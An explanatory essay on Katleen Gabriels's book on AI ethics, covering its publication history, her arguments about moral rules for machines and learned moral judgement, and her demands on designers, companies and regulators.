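# Katleen Gabriels's "Regels voor robots" and "Conscientious AI": a book on ethics for machines and their makers

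## What is the book, and how did it come about?

*Regels voor robots: ethiek in tijden van AI* ("Rules for robots: ethics in times of AI") is a short book about the ethics of artificial intelligence (AI) by Katleen Gabriels, a Flemish moral philosopher at Maastricht University in the Netherlands. VUBPress in Brussels published it in November 2019, followed by an English edition, *Conscientious AI: Machines Learning Morals*, dated 2020. The book deals mostly with everyday AI, such as Google's search engine, Facebook's timeline, robot vacuum cleaners and chatbots that hold therapy sessions. Gabriels asks which decisions people should hand over to such machines and which they should keep, whom learning machines learn from, and what the machines' designers owe everyone else.

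### An ethicist among engineers

Gabriels (born 1983) works in computer ethics, the part of moral philosophy that deals with computers and what people do with them. She took degrees in Germanic philology at Leuven and in moral sciences at Ghent, but originally wanted to be a journalist. In *My trap is that I find too many things interesting* (2021), an interview with Maastricht's university newspaper, Observant, she recalled writing her master's thesis on Second Life, an online world that people enter as avatars, because she wondered who they become there and what determines the norms of such a place. A doctoral post on the same subject then opened at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel (VUB), and she took it instead of going into journalism.

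Her 2014 dissertation, *Who's afraid of virtuality?*, combined moral philosophy with an empirical study of everyday moral life in Second Life, according to researchportal.be's *Katleen Gabriels*. In Maastricht University's *Rules for robots*, an interview about the book, she later said she had learned that people bring a sense of reciprocity and a wish to be loved, and that these give rise to a morality that is "not inherent in the virtual world". After her dissertation, she did postdoctoral work on the Internet of Things (household and other objects with a network connection). In April 2017 she became an assistant professor at Eindhoven University of Technology, where she taught compulsory ethics courses to future designers. She moved to Maastricht in 2019, partly because Dutch universities gave the ethics of technology more room in their programmes than Flemish ones did. Maastricht University's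 *Katleen Gabriels* lists her as an associate professor since 2024.

The book originated in the months around that move. For the academic year 2018–2019, the VUB's engineering faculty awarded her the Willy Calewaert Chair, a one-year appointment whose holder gives a series of lectures. VUB's *About the chair* dates it to 1998 and gives its purpose as examining socially relevant topics and spreading liberal humanist thought. The university runs it with deMens.nu, a Flemish humanist organisation. The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci lectured under the same chair ten years before Gabriels, to mark an anniversary of Darwin's *Origin of Species*. In *Freethinking in Brussels*, Pigliucci (2009) describes Calewaert as a jurist and minister of education who fought for laws on divorce, abortion and the right to die, and who in 1972 proposed that Belgium recognise freethinking as a life stance. Gabriels's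 lectures were for trainee engineers, though the public could also attend.

She opened the series on 22 November 2018 with a lecture called *Waarom is technologie niet neutraal?* (Gabriels, 2018), or "Why is technology not neutral?" Gabriels holds that no technology is value-neutral. A value-neutral technology would carry no moral choices of its own, and only its users could do right or wrong with it. A year later, an interviewer asked her for the most important conclusion of the finished book. She answered, in Innovation Origins' *No excuse for a sensor designer who ignores dark skin tones* (2019), that it was perhaps that a design is not neutral and that the engineer or client bears responsibility for it. She had also written about designers in *Hebben robotontwerpers vooroordelen?* (Gabriels, 2019), "Do robot designers have prejudices?", an eight-page chapter in a collection from the same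 publisher.

Gabriels called her reason for writing a book "very pragmatic". The chair required her to produce a scientific publication in any form. She chose a book partly because the arrangement guaranteed an English translation, which would bring her more readers. She first wrote out the Brussels lectures and then broadened and deepened them, as she explained in Innovation Origins' *It's utopian to think that people can make infallible AI* (2019).

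The book's intended readership is a little less clear. In the interview she said that the book stemmed from the chair but was "intended for everyone", since the newspapers were full of AI and the debate needed clarifying. Her staff page at Maastricht University instead describes it as a translation of academic research for engineers and computer scientists that "found its way to the general public". Both descriptions can be true of lectures that she rewrote for print. The university files the Dutch edition under "Popular", although the chair called for something scientific.

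### Two editions and an uncertain date

According to Maastricht University's *Regels voor robots* (2019), Gabriels launched the Dutch edition on 25 November 2019 at Bozar, the arts centre in Brussels. The launch included a panel with the politician Alexander De Croo and the roboticist Bram Vanderborght, among others. A second presentation followed on 8 December in a Maastricht bookshop. The Dutch edition has 172 pages.

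The university's entry for the English book, *Conscientious AI*, lists 174 pages and reproduces the publisher's description, which is aimed at a narrower readership than the Dutch text. In it, the publisher recommends the book as an introductory textbook for undergraduates in ethics and technology, business ethics and digital society. Digital Society is also the name of a bachelor's programme at Maastricht in which Gabriels taught and which she directed from August 2020.

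The English edition's publication date is hard to establish. Before the Brussels launch, *Book presentations Katleen Gabriëls in Brussels and Maastricht*, a notice in her faculty's newsletter, FASoS Weekly, announced it for early 2020 as *Rules for Robots*. The university's interview with her gives the full title as *Rules for Robots. Ethics and Artificial Intelligence*. She gave a talk with nearly the same title in Connecticut on 5 December 2019, according to Maastricht University's *Rules for robots. Ethics & AI* (2019). One Dutch web shop still sells the English edition as *Rules for Robots*, with the ISBN of *Conscientious AI* and a description that uses the newer title.

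Booksellers and book sites give different publication dates for the book. The Belgian chain Standaard Boekhandel lists *Conscientious AI* (Gabriels, 2020) as published on 23 February 2020. Hebban's listing, *Conscientious AI* (2020), gives the same date for the first edition and 7 January 2021 for the latest. Boekhandel Smit lists the paperback, with the same ISBN, as a first printing from December 2020.

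The February date matches the announcement, which is a reason to distrust it, because publishers send planned dates to the trade well in advance and shops do not always correct them. The publisher's English description, which all three sites carry, mentions that the Dutch edition was shortlisted for the Hypatia Prize, a Dutch-language award for philosophy books by women. That shortlist dates from July 2020, when Leiden University's *Shortlist Hypatia-price 2020* (2020) congratulated another nominee. Maastricht University's *Media contributions* (2020) lists an interview Gabriels gave as a nominee that October. Someone therefore wrote or revised the description more than four months after the supposed publication date, though the publisher could have been updating it for a book already on sale.

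*Algorithm and Blues*, a Maastricht University article from shortly before 26 November 2020, credits Gabriels with two books, *Onlife* (her first, from 2016) and *Rules for Robots*, but doesn't mention *Conscientious AI*. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the article also translates the subtitle of *Onlife*, a Dutch book, into English, so *Rules for Robots* may just be a translation of the title *Regels voor robots*. Still, all the evidence except the February date points to later publication. Most likely, *Conscientious AI* was planned for early 2020, delayed, retitled at some point, and published around December 2020.

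It is unclear whether the English text is a plain translation or a revision. Before publication, Gabriels spoke of a translation. Her staff page calls it "the English version", and a faculty notice from Maastricht University calls the Dutch book "an earlier version" of the English one, which could fit either case. The page counts differ by two, which rules out large additions but leaves room for many small changes. The publisher also changed the book's description. The Dutch description, available on the library site Bibliotheek.nl, mentions robot surgeons that perform precision operations and a therapy chatbot named Woebot. The English one instead mentions algorithms that help doctors decide and refers only to "chatbots". It also omits a passage about the media talking up people's fears of robots. These changes are only to sales copy, so it would take a comparison of the two books to show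 whether Gabriels changed her argument.

### How the book is organised

Neither the university's record nor the library and bookshop pages include a table of contents, but the Dutch description probably gives a fair idea of how the book proceeds. It starts with technology that readers already use and notes that people can even outsource moral decisions to algorithms. It then sets aside the worry about robots with self-awareness and free will, because these are a long way off, "and who knows, perhaps never" coming. The publisher presents other questions as the real problems: which decisions we delegate to machines, which we would rather not, and from "whom" self-learning systems actually learn. The description then calls on designers to raise ethical questions before and during the design process (ethics by design), because every product people make is "made with morality". It ends with a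 plea for ethical rules for robots and AI systems and for the engineers who build them.

Gabriels gave Innovation Origins a somewhat different description of her plan. She wanted to set out the current state of the debate on AI, show that parts of it are not new, and explain why the systems are not neutral. To reduce confusion, she also sorted AI's abilities into those that systems already have, those they do not yet have, and those they may never have.

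The sorting matters because the debate Gabriels was entering mixed these categories together. A newspaper reader in 2019 could find a chess program, a self-driving car and a conscious robot in the same article and conclude that they were stages of one process, a few years apart. They call for different responses, because an ability that already exists raises questions for lawmakers and companies now, while one still in development leaves time to prepare. For something that may never arrive, the first question is why anybody should worry about it.

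Her remarks in an interview with Maastricht University, though not taken from the book, suggest how she separated what AI can do from what it cannot do yet. She said AI was "absolutely amazing at computational intelligence like playing chess" but showed hardly any autonomy and struggled with language. She dismissed much of the emotion recognition software on the market as "basically untrustworthy bullshit", so for her, a product being on sale did not prove that AI had the ability. The Dutch description lists only self-aware robots as perhaps never possible. Any such classification reflects the time it was made, and the boundary between what AI can do and what it cannot do yet was always going to move first.

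### Machine ethics, AI ethics and two ways of programming

The Dutch description ends with a plea for rules for robots and rules for engineers, which joins two fields that are easy to confuse, machine ethics and AI ethics. Machine ethics studies whether and how a machine could itself make moral decisions or follow moral rules. One example is whether a programmer could equip a self-driving car to choose rightly when it cannot avoid a crash. AI ethics studies the moral questions that people face in making, selling, using and regulating AI, such as who should answer for a missed tumour when a hospital relies on an algorithm to help diagnose cancer. AI ethics is much the wider field. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* lists autonomous weapons, machine bias in law, privacy and surveillance among its pressing short-term issues, and treats the moral and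 legal status of intelligent machines as an issue for the middle of the century. It includes that later issue in the ethics of AI, so not everyone divides the two fields in the same way.

The other distinction, a technical one, is between rule-based systems and machine learning. A rule-based system follows explicit if-then instructions that its makers wrote in advance, such as "if the income is below this amount, then charge no tax". A machine-learning program derives its behaviour from examples instead. A spam filter of this type gets many thousands of messages that people have already marked as spam or not, and adjusts itself until its sorting agrees with theirs. Gabriels describes the history of AI as a move from rule-based systems towards machine learning. She adds that deep learning, a form of machine learning that uses many-layered networks of simple computing units, has existed since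 the 1980s. She attributes much of its later success to faster processors, cheaper storage and the vast amounts of data that commercial firms could supply.

Either method could be used for machine ethics. Programmers could write down moral rules, as the novelist Isaac Asimov did for his fictional robots in the Three Laws of Robotics, or they could train a system on moral cases. Gabriels outlines the second approach in a later IO+ column, *Can we teach Artificial Intelligence to make moral judgements?* Her model is AlphaGo, the program that mastered the board game Go in part by playing against itself. She suggests that an algorithm given millions of moral scenarios and allowed to learn from its mistakes may find a pattern in what counts as right and wrong.

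Written rules and machine learning differ in where the moral choice is made. The programmer makes it when writing rules, and anyone who can read the code can find it and object. In machine learning it enters through the examples, sometimes without anyone having decided anything. That is why the publisher's question about "whom" machines learn from has the pronoun in quotation marks, and why it would hardly arise for a program that only follows written instructions. This also connects the two fields, because what a machine has learned about right and wrong is a question for machine ethics, but the answer depends on the people who chose the data and their purpose in choosing it.

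Gabriels does both kinds of ethics in the book, but she doesn't give a list of the rules mentioned in its Dutch title. When the interviewer for Innovation Origins raised this, she replied that the book is a plea for rules for robots, "except there isn't a checklist readily available". She said it does contain plenty of rules, many of them for engineers to follow while they design, but that they are less concrete than the interviewer might have expected. As an example, she cited the German code for self-driving cars, which she said is no simple checklist either. She objects to a short list because moral rules depend on context and fallible people cannot build an infallible judge.

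## Can a machine be given morals, according to Gabriels?

Gabriels bases her answer on the two objections to a checklist for robots that she gave Innovation Origins, one about context and the other about human fallibility. The objections are independent, and one is considerably stronger than the other.

### Rules and their exceptions

The best-known rules for robots are Asimov's three laws, which date from a 1942 short story. A robot may not injure a human being or, by doing nothing, let one come to harm. It must obey human orders unless they conflict with the first law, and it must protect itself unless that conflicts with either of the first two. According to her interviewer, Gabriels calls it naive in the book to rely on these laws. One problem is that a robot that can stop a gunman only by injuring him breaks the first law whatever it does.

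Gabriels told Maastricht University that even "Thou shalt not kill" depends on context, since people judge killing in self-defence or in uniform differently. A programmer could add an exception for self-defence, but would then have to define it. The definition would have to cover how immediate the threat must be, and whether it matters if the person under attack could have run away or had started the fight. Each answer needs its own exceptions, which is one reason courts have judges.

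This is a strong argument against any finite list of rules meant to settle every case. It still allows for rules that hold everywhere, and Gabriels endorses one, that AI should never choose between people on the basis of personal characteristics. Such a rule forbids some options but doesn't determine which of the others to take, so it can be absolute and still leave hard cases undecided.

### The car and the bus

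The interviewer raised a dilemma from the book in which a self-driving car carrying a man and his wife must either drive into a ravine or let a bus with twenty passengers end up there. This is a version of the trolley problem, a thought experiment from the 1960s in which a runaway train will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. In another variant, the only way to stop the train is to push a heavy man off a bridge. Gabriels notes that fewer people would do that, although it would also sacrifice one person to save five.

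A car programmed to save the most lives drives into the ravine, killing the two people in it and sparing the twenty on the bus. A car programmed to protect its passengers stays on the road, and the twenty die. Both rules give a clear answer, but it is unclear whether anyone would accept that answer after learning more about the people involved. The interviewer suggested that the bus might be full of drug traffickers on their way to execution, or that the driver might have just invented a cancer drug. Gabriels replied that the book was not meant to address such cases. She herself pointed out that people who say as many as possible should survive will decide differently if the one to die is their partner.

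She takes this to show that the decision depends on context, but the example is weak. A husband's love for his wife explains what he would do, and may excuse it, but it is hardly a reason for the car to do the same. One purpose of deciding in advance is to keep such preferences out of the decision.

Germany had already tried to decide in advance. In June 2017 its Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017), a panel of fourteen including lawyers, engineers, a bishop and car executives, published twenty rules. One of them strictly prohibits distinctions based on personal features such as age, gender or physical condition, so it could not matter who is a trafficker or an inventor. Whether numbers may count is less clear. The same rule forbids offsetting victims against one another, but general programming to reduce the number of injuries may be justifiable. On one reading, a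 manufacturer may design its cars so that fewer people get hurt overall, but a car may not kill two particular people because they are fewer than twenty. Under the same rule, those who help create a traffic risk must not sacrifice people who are not involved. That would count against the couple if the bus passengers were bystanders, but they are travelling by road too.

So the German rules don't tell the car what to do, and the commission did not think they could. Under another rule, a choice between one human life and another depends on the specific situation, and nobody can program it in a way that is beyond ethical question. The commission explains that a driver who kills one person to save several acts unlawfully but is not necessarily culpable. A court decides culpability afterwards, in light of the circumstances, and its reasoning is hard to turn into instructions written beforehand.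 The commission made Gabriels's argument from context two years before her book.

She compared the German code with the Moral Machine, an online experiment that researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) launched in 2016. Each visitor saw thirteen scenarios in which a self-driving car was about to crash, and chose who should live. The scenarios varied nine factors, including the number of people, their age, sex and social status, and whether they were passengers or pedestrians. Edmond Awad and colleagues published the results in *Nature* in October 2018, based on about 40 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. The strongest preferences were for saving humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old.

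Gabriels said the Germans adopted one of these results, the priority of human over animal life. That is unlikely, because the German code came out sixteen months before the results. The commission could have seen early data, but it hardly needed a survey to put people before animals, and the *Nature* paper presents the match as agreement between the rule and public opinion. But respondents also preferred to save the young, which the German rule on age forbids, and Gabriels sides with the rule.

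Her wider objection is that such dilemmas narrow the debate. The car could try to stop, and she asked how often any motorist has had to choose between a young pedestrian on the left and an elderly cyclist on the right. The commission likewise wanted engineers to design cars so that dilemmas do not arise. This is persuasive as a point about priorities, but the question still needs an answer, because large numbers of cars will encounter rare situations and their software will do something. When pressed, Gabriels agreed that countries should settle the matter together. An expert group that the European Commission formed in 2019 has since made 20 recommendations, some of them on dilemmas, though these are only advice.

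"Save the most lives" is a crude form of utilitarianism, the theory that the right action is the one that produces the most happiness overall. In a February 2020 column, Innovation Origins' *Tomorrow is good*, Gabriels considered what a machine would need to apply the theory properly. It would have to put a number on the effect of each action on everyone who counts morally. Those effects have further effects, and if every event had only ten consequences worth counting, there would be a million six steps on. A programmer could set a point at which the machine stops counting, but it might then miss great suffering just beyond that point. She thought the golden rule would be no easier, since a machine would need to work out what it would want in someone else's place. Philosophers also disagree about which theory to use. She concluded that ideas about moral machines were interesting thought experiments,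 but "for the time being, not much more than that".

The argument about counting is flawed because it applies equally to people. No human utilitarian can finish the sum either, and chess programs play superbly even though they stop calculating before they have covered every possibility. But chess players agree on what winning is, so the disagreement over ethical theories is the more serious obstacle.

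### Learning from examples

A machine that learns from examples doesn't need a complete list of rules, so the argument from context has less force against it. Gabriels's own model for such a machine is AlphaGo, which could improve by playing against itself because the rules of Go determine who has won. The comparison fails at an important point, because someone has to judge whether a machine's moral answers are right.

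In *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*, Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2025) trained a language model, Delphi, on 1.7 million judgements of everyday situations by paid online workers. Delphi's verdicts on new examples from the same collection matched the workers' 92.8% of the time. OpenAI's GPT-4, which had no such training, matched them 79.5% of the time, so part of the gap probably reflects Delphi's familiarity with the material.

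Delphi handled context surprisingly well. It judged that killing a bear was wrong, that killing one to save a child was okay, and that killing one to please a child was wrong, although no programmer had written an exception for bears. The researchers also wrote 259 situations with varying amounts of added detail. When a detail changed people's judgement, Delphi's judgement moved in the same direction every time, and agreement was 74.5% when the size of the change was also counted. This undercuts Gabriels's 2020 view, at least for short verdicts on everyday cases. A public version of Delphi was online by 2021, the year after her column.

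Delphi also shows why Gabriels was right to ask whom machines learn from. It learned mostly from educated white Americans, and it labelled eating with the left hand in India as normal, though many people there find it offensive. The researchers also tested it on about 8,000 statements that a particular group has a particular human right. Delphi got 1.3% wrong, most often for poor people and people from regions in conflict. The researchers concluded that learned judgement needs some principles imposed from above, and built a version that added ten written moral rules as a check on what Delphi had learned.

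Learning from a single expert would avoid the crowd's prejudices but leave out disagreement among experts. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* describes MedEthEx, an early program that learned from one medical ethicist. She rated how strongly each of four duties, such as respect for autonomy, applied to each possible response to a case, and said which response was right. The program needed one definite answer per case, so it could not learn from two ethicists who disagreed.

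In her later IO+ column, Gabriels makes the general point that the definition of morality used to train a machine determines its judgements. That is true, though children also learn their morals from particular people with particular views. Her point shows that a moral machine cannot be neutral, but it doesn't show that such a machine is impossible.

In the same column, she also says that a good moral judgement has to come with arguments, because only then can others tell whether it is arbitrary or prejudiced. Delphi's answers of a few words don't meet this condition.

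### Fallible makers

Gabriels likes to quote Kant's remark that nothing quite straight can be made from wood as crooked as that which people are made of. She uses it to ask how inconsistent and fallible beings can teach a machine to make better moral decisions than they do.

The quotation supports the claim that nobody will build an infallible machine, which few would dispute, but it doesn't show that nobody can build one more reliable than people. *AI Moral Enhancement* (2023), an article Gabriels wrote with the American philosopher Richard Volkman, gives a counterexample from Go. In its 2016 match against the champion Lee Sedol, AlphaGo made a move that experts first took for a mistake but that turned out to be brilliant. Gabriels accepts the point for medicine too. She told the university that software for helping diagnose breast cancer may one day be so accurate that it would be immoral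 not to use it.

Doctors, however, can check a diagnosis against a biopsy, and there is no equivalent test for moral judgments. The 2023 article uses this to make a better argument than the one from fallibility. People can't know whether a machine gives the right moral answers unless they already know those answers, and they don't. I find no easy reply to that if the claim is that a machine is morally superior in every respect. But people can notice some faults without a complete moral theory, such as a judge overlooking a fact or treating two similar cases differently. A machine that made these mistakes less often would be better in a way that people could check.

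### An adviser or a mentor?

Giubilini and Savulescu propose a machine with that more modest aim in *The Artificial Moral Advisor*, published online in 2017 and in print the next year. They start from human weakness, as Gabriels does, but treat it as a reason to build the machine. They argue that people lack the time to gather the relevant facts, fail to stick to their own principles, and often don't act on their own best judgement.

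The user tells the adviser what he or she values, or answers questions that allow it to work this out. It then collects information, compares the options and recommends the one that best fits those values. Someone who cares about animal welfare might ask it to recommend a restaurant. Its advice always has the form "if these are your principles, then do this". The adviser is modelled on the philosopher Roderick Firth's "ideal observer", an imaginary judge who knows all the facts and is impartial, unemotional and consistent. Unlike Firth's observer, the adviser takes its values from the user.

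Without limits, the adviser would serve a psychopath as well as a saint, so Giubilini and Savulescu add basic moral filters, chosen by experts, to stop it from advising anyone to kill or steal. They admit that killing is sometimes justified and accept that the adviser would be no help in those cases. Another objection is that some of its advice would strike users as wrong. Giubilini and Savulescu reply that this is useful because it would make people reconsider either their principles or their intuitions.

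Gabriels discussed the idea in Innovation Origins' *Moral advice straight from the computer* (September 2020). She imagined a "virtual Socrates" that asks questions, points out flaws in a person's thinking and then gives advice. She accepted that AI might be more consistent and better informed than people, depending on its data, but she thought the technical problems were enormous and morality was too sensitive to context.

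By 2023 her objection had changed. Volkman and Gabriels think an AI might eventually learn moral thinking as well as any human, but say it would be unwise to let it do people's thinking for them. Moral judgement is a skill that weakens without practice, and people who had lost it could no longer correct the machine. They also doubt that consistency is always a virtue. Rosa Parks broke the law in 1955 when she refused to give up her bus seat to a white passenger, and a machine that followed existing laws could have hindered the progress that followed. This example is a good argument against a machine that enforces the law, but a weaker one against the adviser Giubilini and Savulescu propose, which could recommend refusal to anyone who put equality first.

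Their main criticism is that an adviser that only helps people follow their existing values doesn't improve them much, while one that pushes them towards better values forces those who disagree to either obey the machine or carry on as before. This choice seems too stark to me, since an adviser could also give reasons and let the user weigh them.

Volkman and Gabriels instead propose a group of "AI mentors", each trained in a different tradition, such as a virtual Epictetus and a virtual Confucius. Somebody would still have to choose the traditions. The mentors would argue with the user and with each other. The user would learn to judge better, much as a reader does from a library, and would keep the final decision. Volkman and Gabriels thought this might be possible with existing technology, and cite a version of the language model GPT-3 trained on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's work.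 Experts often mistook its output for Dennett's own writing. For Gabriels, this was a big change from 2020, when moral machines were mostly thought experiments.

Later work gives some support to her worry about dependence. In *Rage against the authority machines*, Landes, Voinea and Uszkai (2024) argue that moral advisers should inspire people to act well instead of telling them what to do. In experiments for a dissertation at Regensburg, Wolff found that AI advice swayed people's choices in nine life-and-death dilemmas about as much as human advice did. This shows that AI advice influences people, but not that using it worsens their judgement over time.

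### Language models as moral judges

People now bring moral questions to general chatbots, which can also give the arguments that Gabriels found missing. Dillion, Mondal and colleagues (2025), in *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise*, compared advice from OpenAI's GPT-4o with that of Kwame Anthony Appiah, the philosopher who writes the *New York Times* column "The Ethicist". Nine hundred people rated advice on 50 dilemmas and found GPT-4o's advice more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct. Nuance was the only quality on which the two did not differ significantly, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*.

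The study measured what readers thought of the advice, not whether it was right, and they may have been responding to the prose. *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs* argues this about a similar experiment that compared GPT-4 with undergraduates. The explanation is less convincing here because Appiah is a much better writer than most undergraduates, but it is still possible. Either way, the result is hard to reconcile with the view that moral advice from a machine is a thought experiment.

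GPT-4o did worse on a different test, agreement with ordinary people. Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026) describes a study that compared two OpenAI models' ratings of 60 situations with those of 940 people. The models' ratings correlated with the human ones, but differed clearly from them in 52 of the 60 cases and tended to be too extreme. Both models are old, so the results are weak evidence about current ones.

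A bigger problem is that most tests measure the wrong thing. *Beyond Verdicts*, by Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, surveys 69 studies of moral competence in language models. All but one scored the models' verdicts, and 52 compared the answers with a reference standard, although reasonable people often disagree about moral questions. Only 33 asked for reasons. Only one required the model to find the morally relevant facts in a raw stream of information, as people have to in daily life. Gabriels's demands for context and argument are therefore close to what the survey finds missing. *Beyond Verdicts* also warns that a model's grasp of moral concepts does not predict whether it will act on them.

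Companies meanwhile have to decide what to teach their models. In January 2026 Anthropic published a new constitution for its model Claude. It describes the character and values the company wants Claude to have, and the company uses it in training. The previous version was a list of standalone principles. Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* explains that the company now also gives its reasons, so that the model can exercise judgement in new situations. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* says that rules can fail when a model follows them rigidly in cases where they don't serve their purpose. This is almost exactly Gabriels's argument from context. She concluded from it that nobody could program morality as a set of rules and that moral machines were still speculative, whereas Anthropic tries to train for judgement and keeps firm rules for cases where mistakes would be very serious.

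The constitution describes Anthropic's aims and is not evidence that Claude has good judgement. The company also admits that judgement is less predictable than rules and harder for outsiders to evaluate. People can read the constitution, as they can the German code, but they cannot read what the model has learned from it.

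## What does the book ask of designers, companies and governments?

Anthropic wrote down the values it wanted Claude to have. Most companies never do this for their products. But if no design is value-neutral, as Gabriels concludes, those products still reflect moral choices. People who disagree often blame the user instead of the tool, as defenders of gun ownership do.

In Feldman's *Algorithms are neither neutral nor value-free*, an interview from before the book, Gabriels replied that an engineer's design affects how people can use a technology. One can accept this without believing that objects have values of their own. Designers decide what a product makes easy, what it makes hard and for whom, and those decisions can be unfair even if nobody discussed them. Gabriels's demands on designers depend only on this point, which is hard to deny.

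### How moral choices get into a product

Gabriels's stock example is a public-toilet soap dispenser whose sensor failed to detect dark skin. It appears in the book and in *Episode 1*, a 2021 Maastricht University podcast. Such dispensers usually shine infrared light and release soap when a hand reflects enough of it back. Someone has to set that threshold. If the designers test it only on pale hands, the dispenser seems to work, but people whose skin reflects less light get no soap.

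Her second example is crash-test dummies, which engineers long modelled on men. She said that women suffer whiplash more easily because they have less muscle in the neck and upper body. She dated the first dummy modelled on the average European woman to 2014. That date is uncertain and depends on whether one counts computer models and prototypes or only dummies used in official tests, but her argument doesn't depend on the exact year.

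With image searches, the problem was the data. Gabriels told Maastricht University that a Google search for "three white teenagers" brought up pages of stock photos, while "three black teenagers" brought up mugshots. Nobody at Google need have chosen the pictures, because a search engine ranks what other people have published and labelled. Google is still responsible for the ranking, even if it isn't responsible for the photographs, because users may take the mugshots for a fair picture of black teenagers. As Gabriels had told Feldman, too many people think that Google ranks its results by reliability.

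Gabriels's last example, distraction by design, is deliberate. She said that people in the industry sit around a desk working out how to make products as distracting as possible. Autoplay starts the next video before the viewer has decided to watch it. Endless scrolling removes the bottom of the page, where a reader might have stopped. Companies that depend on advertising have an obvious reason to want both features.

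### A mistake or a moral failing?

The interviewer for Innovation Origins doubted that the soap dispenser had much to do with ethics and asked whether it was "just plain stupidity", since the designers had surely not done it on purpose. Gabriels agreed that they had not, but called this a weak defence. She said that designers make moral choices as well as functional ones, and that these designers had failed to test their product on a diverse group although everyone uses public toilets. When the interviewer said that excluding people deliberately would be worse, Gabriels accepted the distinction but said designers were still responsible.

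The two were partly talking about different things. A designer who wanted to stop black people from getting soap would be guilty of intentional discrimination. One who never thought of testing the sensor on dark skin is negligent if a reasonable designer would have thought of it. Responsibility for effects can apply even if nobody was careless, so a manufacturer may still have to repair a faulty product or pay for the damage it does.

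Gabriels's reply succeeds against the dispenser's designers because they were negligent. Everybody knows that skin colour varies, and the test would have cost almost nothing. The reply works less well as a general rule, because she describes having only one type of user in mind as a choice. People who overlook something haven't chosen to, which is why negligence is a separate kind of fault. Reasonable testing would also miss some harmful effects, and the maker should then put things right but doesn't deserve blame.

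The excuse gets weaker with each case, since a team that designs a sensor after the dispenser became famous can hardly say that nobody had thought of the problem. In the podcast, Gabriels warned that people soon forget past mistakes with technology.

Users bear some responsibility too, Gabriels said, but they lack the power of the designer, who can steer them. An advertising-funded platform targets their mental weaknesses, and they give up their data, time and attention in exchange for the free service. Staying away is only a partial solution, because Facebook also tracks people who don't use it.

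This is a good argument for holding companies responsible, but a weaker one for blaming individual engineers. The programmer who writes the autoplay function may have no more say over the business model than viewers do. Gabriels partly allows for this by naming the client alongside the engineer. Still, much of what she asks of designers assumes that their employers will let them act on their moral judgement.

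### Her remedies

Her broadest remedy is ethics by design, which would catch moral problems while the design is still easy to change. Under this approach, the dispenser's makers would have tested it on different hands before selling it. Gabriels made a similar complaint about Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that soon posted inappropriate messages. She thought Microsoft should have considered a moral guideline before releasing Tay on Twitter, and that society should debate such guidelines instead of leaving them to companies and experts.

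Designers cannot foresee every effect of a product, however, so they also need to watch what happens after its release. Gabriels cites Tony Fadell, a former Apple engineer and one of the iPhone's designers, who noticed his children constantly checking their phones at dinner. As she tells it, he realised that he and his colleagues had designed for people like themselves, in their twenties, single and childless, and had never considered family life. They could have consulted some parents, but anyone would have found it hard to predict what years of smartphones would do to family dinners.

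Fadell's story also supports Gabriels's call for mixed design teams. A colleague with dark skin would probably have found the dispenser's fault on the first try. Gabriels also wants a mix of disciplines, so that philosophers and designers can discuss problems such as privacy in advance. But no team is large enough to include every kind of user, so mixed teams don't replace testing.

Compulsory ethics courses, like those Gabriels taught at Eindhoven, would take longer to have an effect. She expects them to become as normal as ethics teaching in medicine. The courses are meant to make students aware of what their design choices imply and teach them to reflect together. "Don't come to us for the truth!" she told the university. She told Observant that some future engineers see her as their parish priest. She gave no evidence in these interviews that graduates of such courses design better products.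 A course also can't give them the authority to delay a launch.

According to the university, Gabriels's book also proposes a version of the Hippocratic oath in which designers would swear to do no harm. Fadell had argued for something similar, and Gabriels was especially pleased that developers had come up with the idea themselves. OCTAI's *Oxford Oath and open letter text* is a public draft of another oath, from a group at Oxford. TIME's *AI Engineers Need Their Own Hippocratic Oath. Here's What It Should Say* calls for a "Hinton Oath", named after the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, and points out that AI engineers still graduate without making any such pledge.

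An oath would give conscientious engineers something to cite when they refuse a task, but it wouldn't protect them the way licensing protects doctors. A doctor who breaks the rules can lose the licence to practise, and a hospital can't replace its surgeons with unlicensed ones. *AI's Hippocratic Oath* (Sharma, 2025) proposes to make AI engineering a profession, which would shift control over the design of systems from companies to engineers. This would address the weakness, although companies would presumably fight it much harder than an oath. Gabriels conceded in 2021 that "just an oath is not enough" and said that governments also needed adequate policies, where many obstacles remained.

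She also thinks companies should have to publish how accurate their products are. This would be most useful for products such as emotion recognition software, much of which she considers worthless. But a single figure can mislead. If one user in ten has dark skin, a dispenser that fails only for users with dark skin is still 90% accurate. Companies would therefore need to publish figures for separate groups as well.

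Gabriels's demand for explanations already had some basis in law. She said that the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, gives people a right to know how AI reaches a decision, but that companies often can't or won't tell them. Regulators can enforce the law when companies refuse, but the problem is harder when companies can't explain a decision, because the makers of a deep-learning system may not know why it gave a particular answer.

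The GDPR also gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing. *A health-conformant reading of the GDPR's right* (2024) reports that legal scholars have severely criticised this right as ineffective in practice. The EU's Court of Justice did not interpret it until December 2023, in a case about credit scoring.

### The benefits scandal

By 2021 Gabriels was using the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, a much more serious example than the soap dispenser, to show that developers' values can end up in a technology's design, consciously or not. As she and Observant described the scandal, the tax office wrongly classified thousands of parents as frauds. An algorithm assessed whether each applicant posed a risk, and it seemed more likely to flag people with dual nationality or an exotic-sounding name.

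The scandal supports her claim about neutrality, but it doesn't fit her contrast between designers and users very well. The algorithm's user was the tax office, not the parents, who couldn't take their applications elsewhere. A programmer's oath would have done little for them if the tax office saw a foreign name as a warning sign. They needed rules that bound the tax office and somebody to enforce them.

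### What the AI Act requires

The EU has since passed roughly the kind of law Gabriels wanted. The AI Act, in force since August 2024, bans some uses of AI and sets requirements for others according to their risk. According to the European Commission's *AI Act*, one reason for the law is that people may find it difficult to tell whether an AI system has treated them unfairly, for example when they apply for public benefits.

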